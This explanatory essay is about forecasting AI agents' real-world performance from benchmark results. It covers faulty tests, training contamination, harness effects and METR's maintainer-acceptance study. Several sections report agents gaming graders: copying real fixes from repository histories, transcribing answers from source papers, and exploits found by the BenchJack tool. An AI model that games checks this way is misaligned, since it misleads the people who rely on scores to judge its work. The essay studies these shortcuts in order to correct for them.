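# Forecasting how AI agents will perform, how fast and at what cost, from benchmark results

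## What a benchmark score tells a forecaster

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results. Researchers and companies run AI systems on the tasks and publish a score, usually a percentage. Older benchmarks mostly asked a model one question and graded one answer. Many newer ones test agents, which are AI models that repeatedly take an action with a tool, read the result and choose the next action until they end the task. Companies already use agents for programming, customer support and research, and employers, investors and governments want to know how much of that work agents will finish, how dependably, how quickly and at what price. Direct evidence from workplaces is scarce and comes late, while benchmark scores often appear the day a new model does. Forecasters therefore tend to start from the scores, and to use a score well they need to know what produced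 it.

### One task, from prompt to score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI built with the researchers behind an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Each task began as a real bug report about one of twelve open-source Python projects, along with the fix that the project eventually adopted. In one report, a user of sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, gave the function `kernS` the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The function crashed because it read a variable before giving it a value.

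The agent starts with the text of that report and a copy of the sympy code from before the repair. It sees neither the repair nor the tests that came with it.

A language model on its own can only produce text, so it needs software around it, called a harness (or scaffold), to open files and run code. The harness gives the model its tools, files and memory and sets its limits. One very plain harness, mini-SWE-agent, provides only a command line. On each turn the model writes a command, and the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation. For the sympy bug, a sensible approach would be to find the file that contains `kernS`, reproduce the crash, change a few lines and try the example again. A run stops when the model issues a command that prints an agreed completion marker, or when it reaches a limit on steps or spending (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*).

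The marker only records that the model stopped on its own. The grader determines whether it completed the task. Here the grader is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check its output. One group of tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, and checks that `kernS` now turns the text into the right expression. A second group passed both before and after the repair, and catches edits that fix `kernS` but break something else. The attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes, so an agent that stops the crash but breaks one old feature gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so 300 successes on the 500 tasks make 60%.

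Other benchmarks use other graders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts them into code, AI models that follow a scoring guide, and human experts. Code is cheap and repeatable but may reject a good answer in an unexpected form. Models handle open-ended work better, but somebody has to check their grades against human judgment. Experts come closest to a user's opinion but are slow and expensive. One task in the original SWE-bench shows how code can reject a good answer. The bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings, and the hidden test required a warning in the exact words that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not read. Failing that task is almost no evidence of what the agent can do. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the tasks for such problems when it created the Verified set.

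The score also depends on both the model and the harness. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 23% with one harness and 33.2% with another. To compare models fairly, the SWE-bench team keeps a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. Those scores are the right ones for choosing between models, but forecasting how a commercial coding product will perform requires a score from the product's own harness, which may be much higher or lower.

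### Four quantities that a pass rate leaves open

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports a pass@k of 89%, among other figures, and the usual conclusion from those figures is to deploy the assistant. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If k were 5, attempts were independent and tasks were equally hard, an agent that succeeds on 36% of single attempts would reach 89%, and an engineer would still have to find a successful attempt among the five. A single-attempt pass rate is less misleading, but it still does not measure anything the firm cares about.

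The acceptance rate is the share of attempts that the person who needs the work would accept as finished. In open-source software, that person is a maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project and cares about readable code as well as working code. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing changes from agents of 2024 and 2025. Some benchmarks grade work more as a customer would. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, people compare an AI's deliverable with a professional's.

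Reliability is how consistently an agent performs when it repeats the same task. Suppose two agents both score 75%. Agent A always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while agent B has a 75% chance of success on every task. If each agent tries every task three times, A succeeds all three times on 75% of the tasks, and B does so on about 42% (0.75³). A benchmark that runs each task once gives both agents 75%, so it can't distinguish them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a measure that can: for each task, take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. Agent A gets 1 and agent B gets 0.25. An employer would much prefer A, since staff can learn which tasks not to give it.

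Benchmarks often come with times that are easy to misread. Annotators judged that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. These estimates of human effort are useful as a measure of difficulty, but the agent's running time is a separate measurement. Neither the estimates nor the running time includes the minutes somebody spends writing the request, reading the result and sending it back.

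Cost varies a great deal between systems with similar scores. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a SWE-bench blog post reported that the smaller GPT-5-mini scored only about five percentage points lower at a far lower price. A harness can also raise its score at extra cost by generating several solutions and submitting the best one. A buyer needs to know the cost per finished task, which is the total spent on the agent, checking, retries and people who take over when it fails, divided by the number of tasks finished. An agent that is cheap to run may cost more per finished task if its mistakes take an hour to find.

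### Whether the test measures the ability, and whether it predicts

Construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, is the extent to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The written theory test for a driving licence is a good measure of whether a learner knows the road signs but would be a poor measure of driving, since a learner can know every sign and still drive badly. Benchmarks that use professional exams are open to the same criticism. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

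*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into the phenomenon it is about, the task that stands in for that phenomenon, and the metric that scores the task, which helps in looking for the weak point. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. If the phenomenon for SWE-bench Verified is "software engineering", the tasks cover only a thin slice of it. Nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and about 90% are fixes that take under an hour. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python projects on their own. That seems right, and it also shows that construct validity depends on the claim being made,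 since the same score can support a claim about small bug fixes but not one about designing a new system.

Predictive validity is how well scores, or the ranking they give, predict results on different tasks or in use. A school with an entrance exam can check this by comparing pupils' exam marks with their grades a year later, without a theory of what the exam measures. Marks can predict grades even if the exam doesn't measure what it is meant to. They might do so mainly because some families pay for tutors who help with both, and the prediction would then weaken once the school gave everyone a tutor. Similarly, if developers tune their agents to a benchmark, its scores can keep rising without a matching gain in the work those scores used to predict.

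There is little evidence on either property for agents. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks of language models and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes judging agent leaderboards by predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between systems' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks outside it. The paper presents this as a research agenda and acknowledges that much of it is still untested.

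### Predicting the order and predicting the level

That definition concerns ranks, and a claim about ranks is much weaker than a claim about success rates. If three agents have pass rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, and customers accept half of whatever passes, the acceptance rates are 40%, 35% and 30%. The benchmark ranks the agents correctly, but its pass rates are twice the acceptance rates.

A ranking of agents stays the same if a distortion multiplies every score by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) makes this argument and supports it with tests on eight agent benchmarks, in which predictions of the rankings from a selection of tasks held up better than predictions of the scores. Those tests concern rankings on the benchmarks themselves, which may not carry over to a workplace. Suppose one agent scores 80% on a benchmark and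 another scores 70%. If customers accept half of the first agent's passing work and three quarters of the second's, the first ends at 40% and the second at 52.5%, which reverses the ranking.

Whether a firm needs to know how agents rank or how well they will perform depends on the decision. The ranking is enough for a firm that has already decided to use an agent and only has to pick one. A firm deciding how many people to hire next year needs to predict how well the agent will perform, which is harder.

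### Writing a question that has an answer

Anyone forecasting a level needs to state precisely what they are predicting, because informal wording causes trouble even between people who want to be fair. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 the parties could not tell who had won because nobody had defined "regularly" or "restaurant", so they needed an arbiter.

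The forecasting site Metaculus asks its question writers to avoid this by defining terms, naming a source, planning for odd cases and stating a date. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* also recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which they credit to Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who sees the future could tell for certain whether the event happened. "Will agents do bookkeeping?" fails because the answer depends on how the question is read. The answer is already yes if sorting bank transactions counts, since ordinary accounting software does that automatically, but it may always be no if the question requires that no company anywhere employs a bookkeeper.

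A version that passes might run as follows.

> How many of 100 monthly closings prepared by an AI agent will accountants accept? The organiser draws the closings at random from the clients of three accounting firms. Each covers one company with fewer than 20 employees and one month that ended after the agent's model was released. The agent receives the bank statements, invoices, receipts and previous ledger. It must enter every transaction, reconcile the ledger with the bank and list whatever it cannot resolve. An accountant who does not know who prepared the books accepts a closing if she would sign it off without changing any entry. The operator chooses one model and one harness, both on public sale, before seeing any of the companies. Each closing gets one attempt, limited to $25 in fees and 24 hours. The client may answer up to five written questions, and nobody else may help. The question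 is void unless the organiser publishes the count by 31 December 2027 (UTC).

The numbers are illustrative, and a real question would name the organiser and the firms, but each clause has a purpose. The rule about months keeps the finished accounts out of the model's training data. Allowing five questions makes the test more like the job, since human bookkeepers also ask their clients questions. Without the limit on fees, an operator could run the agent fifty times and submit only the best result. Asking for a count avoids an arbitrary pass mark, such as all 100, where the answer would depend on one or two unusual companies.

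The last clause deals with what Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* calls trivial pathways, where something unrelated to the real uncertainty settles the question. Its example is a forecast of when an AI will beat people at the game Angry Birds, which depends on whether anyone with money and skill tries. If a missing trial counted as zero, the bookkeeping forecast would mostly be a forecast of the organiser's budget. Voiding the question has a drawback too. If organisers only run such trials when agents look promising, the forecaster has to predict the result on the assumption that agents already look promising.

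With small changes, the same question can cover reliability, time or cost. For reliability, the agent closes each set of books three times, and only the sets that pass every time count. For time, the quantity to forecast is the median number of hours from handover to signature. For cost, it is the total bill, including the accountant's hours, divided by the number of closings she accepted. The question's title should claim no more than its criteria cover, a point on the Metaculus checklist for approving questions. A title such as "Agents will do bookkeeping" claims much more than a result on 100 small companies could support.

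To answer a question from a published score, a forecaster first checks whether the score can be trusted. The forecaster then estimates how much of the work that passes the tests would be accepted, and finds out whether scores carry over to longer, multimodal and physical tasks. The next step is to estimate reliability, working time and cost per finished task, and then extrapolate to the date in the question. Finally, the forecaster makes a deployment forecast that can be scored against what happens.

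## Checking whether the score can be trusted

An agent can score 80% by doing 80% of the tasks properly, by doing nearly all of them properly on a benchmark with some broken tests, or by doing half of them and copying answers it found for another 30%. A forecaster therefore has to find out how the agent got its score, starting with the tasks, because a broken task makes every later check harder to interpret.

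### Faulty tasks and tests

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked the ones they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems.

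Most of these faults make correct work fail. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code, so that it reads type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Tests this strict affected 35.5% of the audited problems. Another 18.8% had tests for behaviour the task didn't ask for. For example, a sympy task describes one missing root in a function, but the original fix dealt with three separate issues and the tests cover all of them.

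The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose because models often failed them, since strict tests would show up among such problems. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible and everything else were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models already scored 81%, so the benchmark would have had almost no room left to measure progress.

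An audit that starts from failures also misses tests that check too little, because incomplete fixes pass and the task looks easy. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both kinds of fault. Published in July 2026, it covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended in February as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final call, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The real share could be somewhat higher, since the 445 unflagged tasks did not get the same scrutiny.

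Some of the broken tasks had strict tests or vague or misleading prompts, which mostly lower scores. Others had tests with low coverage, which raises scores. The engineers picked low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents picked it in only 4.1%.

A little algebra shows what a mixture of faults does. Suppose a share a of the tasks has tests so strict that correct work always fails, a share b has tests so loose that anything passes, and the agent can really do a share p of tasks of every kind. Its score is then

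S = (1 − a − b)p + b.

If a benchmark's tests reject 10% of correct solutions and accept 10% of incorrect ones, an agent that can do 90% of the tasks scores 82%, one that can do 50% scores 50%, and one that can do 20% scores 26%. The errors lower the strongest agent's score and raise the weakest agent's, which shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 56.

Running the formula backwards to recover p from a published score can give an impossible result, as it does for SWE-bench Pro. By the engineers' figures, b is 9.4% and a is the remaining 24.7%. The best score OpenAI cites, 80.3%, then gives a true success rate of 108%. So models must have been passing many tests that a solver with only the prompt should fail. Some passes were probably good guesses, since an agent can often infer a project's conventions from nearby code, and others may have come from knowing the real fix. It is safer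 to remove the faulty tasks and recompute the score on the rest.

In 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, corrected FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. In May, Epoch announced on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it released a second version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Such errors can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public sample problem with a mistake in its wording, which several models had answered correctly as written. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a short item on a news aggregator,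 the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. A forecaster who needed only the ranking therefore lost little by using the old scores, but one who drew a trend line through old and new scores together would have mistaken the corrections for progress.

Faulty tasks had their largest effect on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must follow a written policy. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. In some the answer key contradicted the policy, in others the simulated customer had ambiguous instructions, and the rest had database or grading errors. They measured pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five. Its average over 13 agents was 20.8% on all the tasks and 40.0% on the 25 left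 after removing the faulty ones, so the faulty half averaged under 2%. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the search for errors began with tasks that almost no agent could solve. Faulty tasks that agents passed would have been harder to spot, and removing some of those would have lowered the average.

When no audit exists, two patterns can be signs of a faulty task. One is that every agent fails it. The other, which Kirgis and colleagues also used, is that better agents fail it more often than worse ones, since a wrong answer key will more reliably fail a strong agent that follows the instructions closely than a weak agent that strays from them.

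### Answers seen in training

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public projects whose repaired code is on the web, where AI developers collect training data. A model may therefore have seen the solutions in training, a problem called contamination. To test for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each model could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID, and Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

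Questioning a model this way shows that it has stored the answer, but not that it uses the answer when fixing a bug. A second finding comes closer to showing use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement doesn't ask for, and in its reasoning the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. It had probably learned that from Django's release notes, so a model can benefit from exposure to a project without having seen the benchmark.

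OpenAI gives no corrected score, and there is no good way to compute one from these results. To show roughly how large the correction could be, 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, about the same as the whole six-month rise in the top score. The contaminated score can't be treated as an upper limit on ability either, because the strict tests also lower it.

The best evidence of how much contamination has inflated a score is a comparison with tasks the model cannot have seen, because they were written after its training data ended or have stayed private. If the unseen tasks are about as hard as the original ones, the drop in score estimates the inflation, and the score on the unseen tasks is the one to use. For private tasks, it also matters who has access. Most FrontierMath problems are unpublished, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and, as Epoch AI discloses, has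 exclusive access to a subset of it. That is a reason to look for results on the problems OpenAI does not hold, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the others.

### Graders that reward work not done

An agent can also find an answer during the test itself, which is a form of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but had obtained roughly a quarter of its correct answers by looking up the real fixes in the projects' histories. Without those answers it would have scored about 61%. SWE-bench Pro had a similar weakness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis found that some models copied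 solutions in this way and dropped the benchmark from its rankings before OpenAI's audit.

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a coding agent that inspects a benchmark's software, lists its weaknesses and writes a program to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. The program must go through the benchmark's official entry point and can use only the information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. They tested BenchJack on ten agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld. It reached near-perfect scores on nine of them and found 219 flaws. Many of the worst flaws arose because the grader relied on something the agent could change or ran in the same environment as the agent. Other flaws left the answers where the agent could get them.

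These results show how easily agents could cheat, but not how often they did in published runs. (The paper also misreports OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which reported tests that reject correct solutions, not tests that pass incorrect ones.) The results on repairs are probably more useful to a forecaster. After one round of patches the original exploits stopped working almost everywhere, but BenchJack soon found new ones, and the exploitable share of tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had sounder designs to begin with, and three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on each. So a changelog entry about a fixed exploit is weak reassurance if the agent and the grader still share an environment.

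The broadest evidence on how often agents take shortcuts in practice comes from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which audited 2,385 traces (step-by-step records of runs) from 15 agent benchmarks. An AI judge looked for evidence in each trace that the benchmark left a shortcut open, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. Reading a hidden file didn't count if the agent never used what it read. On 53 traces labelled by hand, the judge caught 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 honest ones.

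The judge found cheating mostly in two benchmarks. On Frontier Science, which asks for original scientific derivations, it flagged 331 of 494 traces (67.0%), mostly because the agent had found the source paper and transcribed its solution. On AutoLab it flagged 24 of 36. It flagged only 76 (4%) of the other 1,855 traces, even though researchers had picked the runs in five groups of traces because they looked suspicious. Five groups had no cases, although four of those came from internal test suites rather than public benchmarks. These percentages don't estimate how common cheating is across agent benchmarks.

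The Frontier Science figures cover only runs that passed, so they can be used to correct the pass rate. GPT-5.5 passed 283 of 480 attempts, or 59%. If the judge was right to flag 65.0% of those passes as misleading, about 99 remain and the pass rate falls to 21%. The same correction lowers Kimi K2.6's pass rate from 44% to 13%. The corrected rates are probably too low, because an agent that copied a solution might have solved the task without copying, but the judge also missed some copying, which pushes the rates up. Rerunning the tasks without access to the papers would show how often the agents pass when they can't copy from them.

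Shao and colleagues could make that kind of comparison in only five cases, where the shortcut raised the score by between 0.447 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest increase came from an empty submission that received full marks. The smallest was the difference, on a Frontier Science subset, between runs that closely matched the source paper and runs that did not. These are individual cases where a comparison score was available, and the researchers don't average them, so neither figure represents typical inflation.

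### Reading the logs

Most of the corrections above depended on somebody reading what the agents had done. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this should be a normal part of evaluation. They say better benchmarks wouldn't be enough, because designers can't foresee every shortcut and better agents find more of them. A tougher objection is that an agent that finds the answer in a paper has still found the answer, and an employer might be happy with that. They reply that a benchmark is meant to predict what will happen elsewhere. That seems right, and it means that which score to use depends on the job. The 59% may be the better guide for someone who wants published solutions, but it is a poor guide to research on questions that no paper has answered yet.

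The third objection is that long logs need AI judges, which cost money and make mistakes too, so their labels also need checking. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's labels with human labels on logs that weren't used to write its instructions. Shao and colleagues partly did this with 53 traces. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend counting the labels separately for passed and failed runs. If nearly all the shortcuts occur in failed runs, they have not inflated the score much.

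Reading the logs can also reveal failures that don't show up in pass rates. On the τ-Bench tasks where the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. For an airline choosing between them, that difference would matter much more than the scores.

A forecaster with a free afternoon should read perhaps twenty logs, half from passes and half from failures, to check whether the agent did the work when it passed and had a fair chance when it failed. Often it didn't have a fair chance. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. The leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish logs. A company's claim about its own model should be given a wider margin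 of error if it comes without logs.

### The harness behind the number

Logs can reveal how much a harness affects a score, as they did for ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games that come without instructions, and it scores players on how few actions they need compared with people. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reviewed 160 replays from the two models, both of which had scored under 1%. OpenAI's staff then examined attempts by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that the harness was causing much of its confusion. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long.

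OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing the dropped history with summaries, a method called compaction. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as much output, as OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with two harnesses and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, but the two runs used different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model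 thinks before it acts. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort setting, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard runs.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
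| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

One reading is that the 99.9% is due to the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It adds that many outlets, TNW included, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

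OpenAI had already argued in July that a test should use the settings customers get in ChatGPT and Codex, and that a harness that discards a model's reasoning understates what the product can do. The adapter gives the model no hints about the games and lets it keep its earlier reasoning. The model also matters a great deal with those features on, since similar settings had taken GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, though on the public games rather than the semi-private set used for Astra. ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things, and it doesn't claim from either result that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence).

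The table is compatible with both readings. As with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, the shared harness is the better setup for comparing models, and the adapter is closer to the product, at least on tasks like these games. A forecaster can't convert one score into the other with a fixed allowance for the harness, because the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. A forecasting question about whether a model would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026 would have had two correct answers unless it specified the shared harness or the adapter.

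### A checklist

1. Find out which version of the benchmark produced the score and whether anyone has audited it. If there is a corrected version, take the score from that. If there is only a list of faulty tasks, recompute the score without them.
2. Compare the date of the tasks with the end of the model's training data. For older public tasks, look for the same model's score on newer or private ones of similar difficulty.
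3. Check whether the agent could reach the answers or alter what the grader reads, then read some logs from passes to see if it did. Where shortcuts were common, use a rerun without them, or else give a range from the clean passes up to all passes.
4. Write down the model, harness, reasoning effort and number of attempts, and compare them with the conditions in the forecast.
5. Give a verdict. Use the score if it survives all four checks and its harness matches the forecast. Adjust it if the fault has a known size, as on τ-Bench Airline, and widen the forecast's range to allow for errors in the correction. Discard it if the faults have no known size or pull in opposite directions, as with the scores of 2026's leading models on SWE-bench Verified, and look for another benchmark.

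## Converting passed tests into accepted work

After those checks, the forecaster still has to convert the pass rate into an acceptance rate. To measure the gap between the two, someone has to show graded attempts to the person who needs the work and count how many she accepts. If an agent passes a share P of the tasks, and she accepts a share c of the work that passed, the acceptance rate is roughly P × c. This ignores work that fails the tests but that she would have accepted. The published score gives P, so the forecaster has to find c.

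The maintainer study by METR (2026) did this for small bug fixes. METR is a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. The study is a good template for other kinds of work because the reviewers were the projects' real maintainers and METR also measured how strict they were.

### How METR ran the comparison

Programmers propose a change to an open-source project by opening a pull request, which shows the edited lines (the patch) to the project's maintainers, who can merge the patch into the project, ask for changes or close the request. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). Those projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches that METR took from Epoch AI's benchmark runs of five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet,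 Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

Maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where they normally do this work, in private copies of the projects as they stood before each repair. METR did not tell them whether a patch came from a person or an AI, although it concedes that style may have given some away. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards something they would merge, from 0 to 100%. Seeing several solutions to the same bug could have made them harsher or more lenient, but METR found no sign of either.

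Maintainers normally expect a patch to come with tests, but METR told them to overlook missing ones because nobody had asked the agents to write any. The maintainers also had to review the patches without the projects' automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader.

METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection. As a check, the maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where valid work had failed the tests. METR had not drawn those patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found many more overly strict tests, so the rule probably lowers the agents' results by a few points.

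### Why maintainers turned down work that projects had already merged

METR mixed in 47 human patches as a control. All had been reviewed and merged years earlier, yet the maintainers accepted only 68%. They still rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable on average, and about 85% of them at least 80% of the way there. METR concludes that the last details of a patch are partly a matter of taste. The missing automatic checks and the age of the bugs may also have led to some of the rejections.

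These reviewers would therefore accept about 68% of patches from an agent that worked exactly as well as the human authors. METR corrects for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a corrected rate of 50%.

Suppose a share q of an agent's patches is as good as the merged human ones, and the reviewers approve 68% of those patches and none of the others. The reported approval rate is then 0.68q, and dividing it by 0.68 gives q. If the reviewers also approve a share f of the inadequate patches, the reported rate is 0.68q + f(1 − q), and dividing by 0.68 overestimates q. With f at 10%, for example, a reported rate of 34% corresponds to a q of 41%, while the division gives 50%.

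The control group is also small. With 47 patches, the 95% range for the human rate is about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars omit this uncertainty. Dividing 34% by the two ends of that range gives 63% and 43%.

Whether to apply the correction depends on the forecast. A manager who wants to know how many patches her reviewers will approve on first review needs the uncorrected rate, because her reviewers will be strict too. The corrected rate is for comparing an agent's work with a person's. The bookkeeping question in the opening section uses an uncorrected count, but the organiser could include some closings by human bookkeepers to show how much of any shortfall is due to the accountants' strictness.

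### The size of the gap and the reasons for it

Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the correction (standard error 2.2) and 24.2 points below it after (standard error 2.7). The correction divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, so the average pass rate P satisfies (P − 34.9) / 0.68 = P − 24.2, which makes P about 58%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the correction. Dividing these rates by P gives c, the accepted share of passing work, as about 0.39 uncorrected and 0.58 corrected.

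Maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the patch broke something elsewhere in the project, or did not fix the reported bug even though it passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches from it that passed without fixing the bug. The main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 passed almost as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5 (61 versus 63), but its code quality was substantially worse.

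The gap in METR's data also varied by project. After the correction, it was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the data can't separate those projects' standards from the reviewers' own.

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Most SWE-bench Verified tasks take people similar amounts of time, which makes such estimates unstable. METR is confident that the gap is large, but much less confident about the exact horizons.

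### Whether the gap is growing

The corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score. If that continued, forecasters would need to discount the automated score more each year. METR rightly calls the evidence weak. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% range runs from about −1 to 20 points. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

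Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post replying to METR, goes further and argues that acceptance did not improve at all over the last year of the data. The post leaves out one model at a time, fits several lines to the acceptance rates of the rest, and checks how well each line predicts the missing model's rate. A flat line had a smaller squared error (0.0100) than the rising one (0.0129).

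I would not read much into this result, because the test has only five models. A sloping line fitted to four noisy points can easily miss the fifth by more than a flat line does, even when there is a real upward trend. GPT-5, which has weak code quality, also comes near the end of the series and pulls it down. The slowdown, the standstill and a constant gap are all possible, and a constant gap is a reasonable central guess until somebody tests more models.

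### One attempt and no feedback

The agents had a single attempt, while the people who wrote the control patches could respond to comments before their work was merged, as most developers can. METR acknowledges that this puts the agents at a disadvantage, and does not claim that the models are unable to satisfy maintainers. It thinks better prompts and some tuning of the harness could fix many of the quality problems. The study used only one harness.

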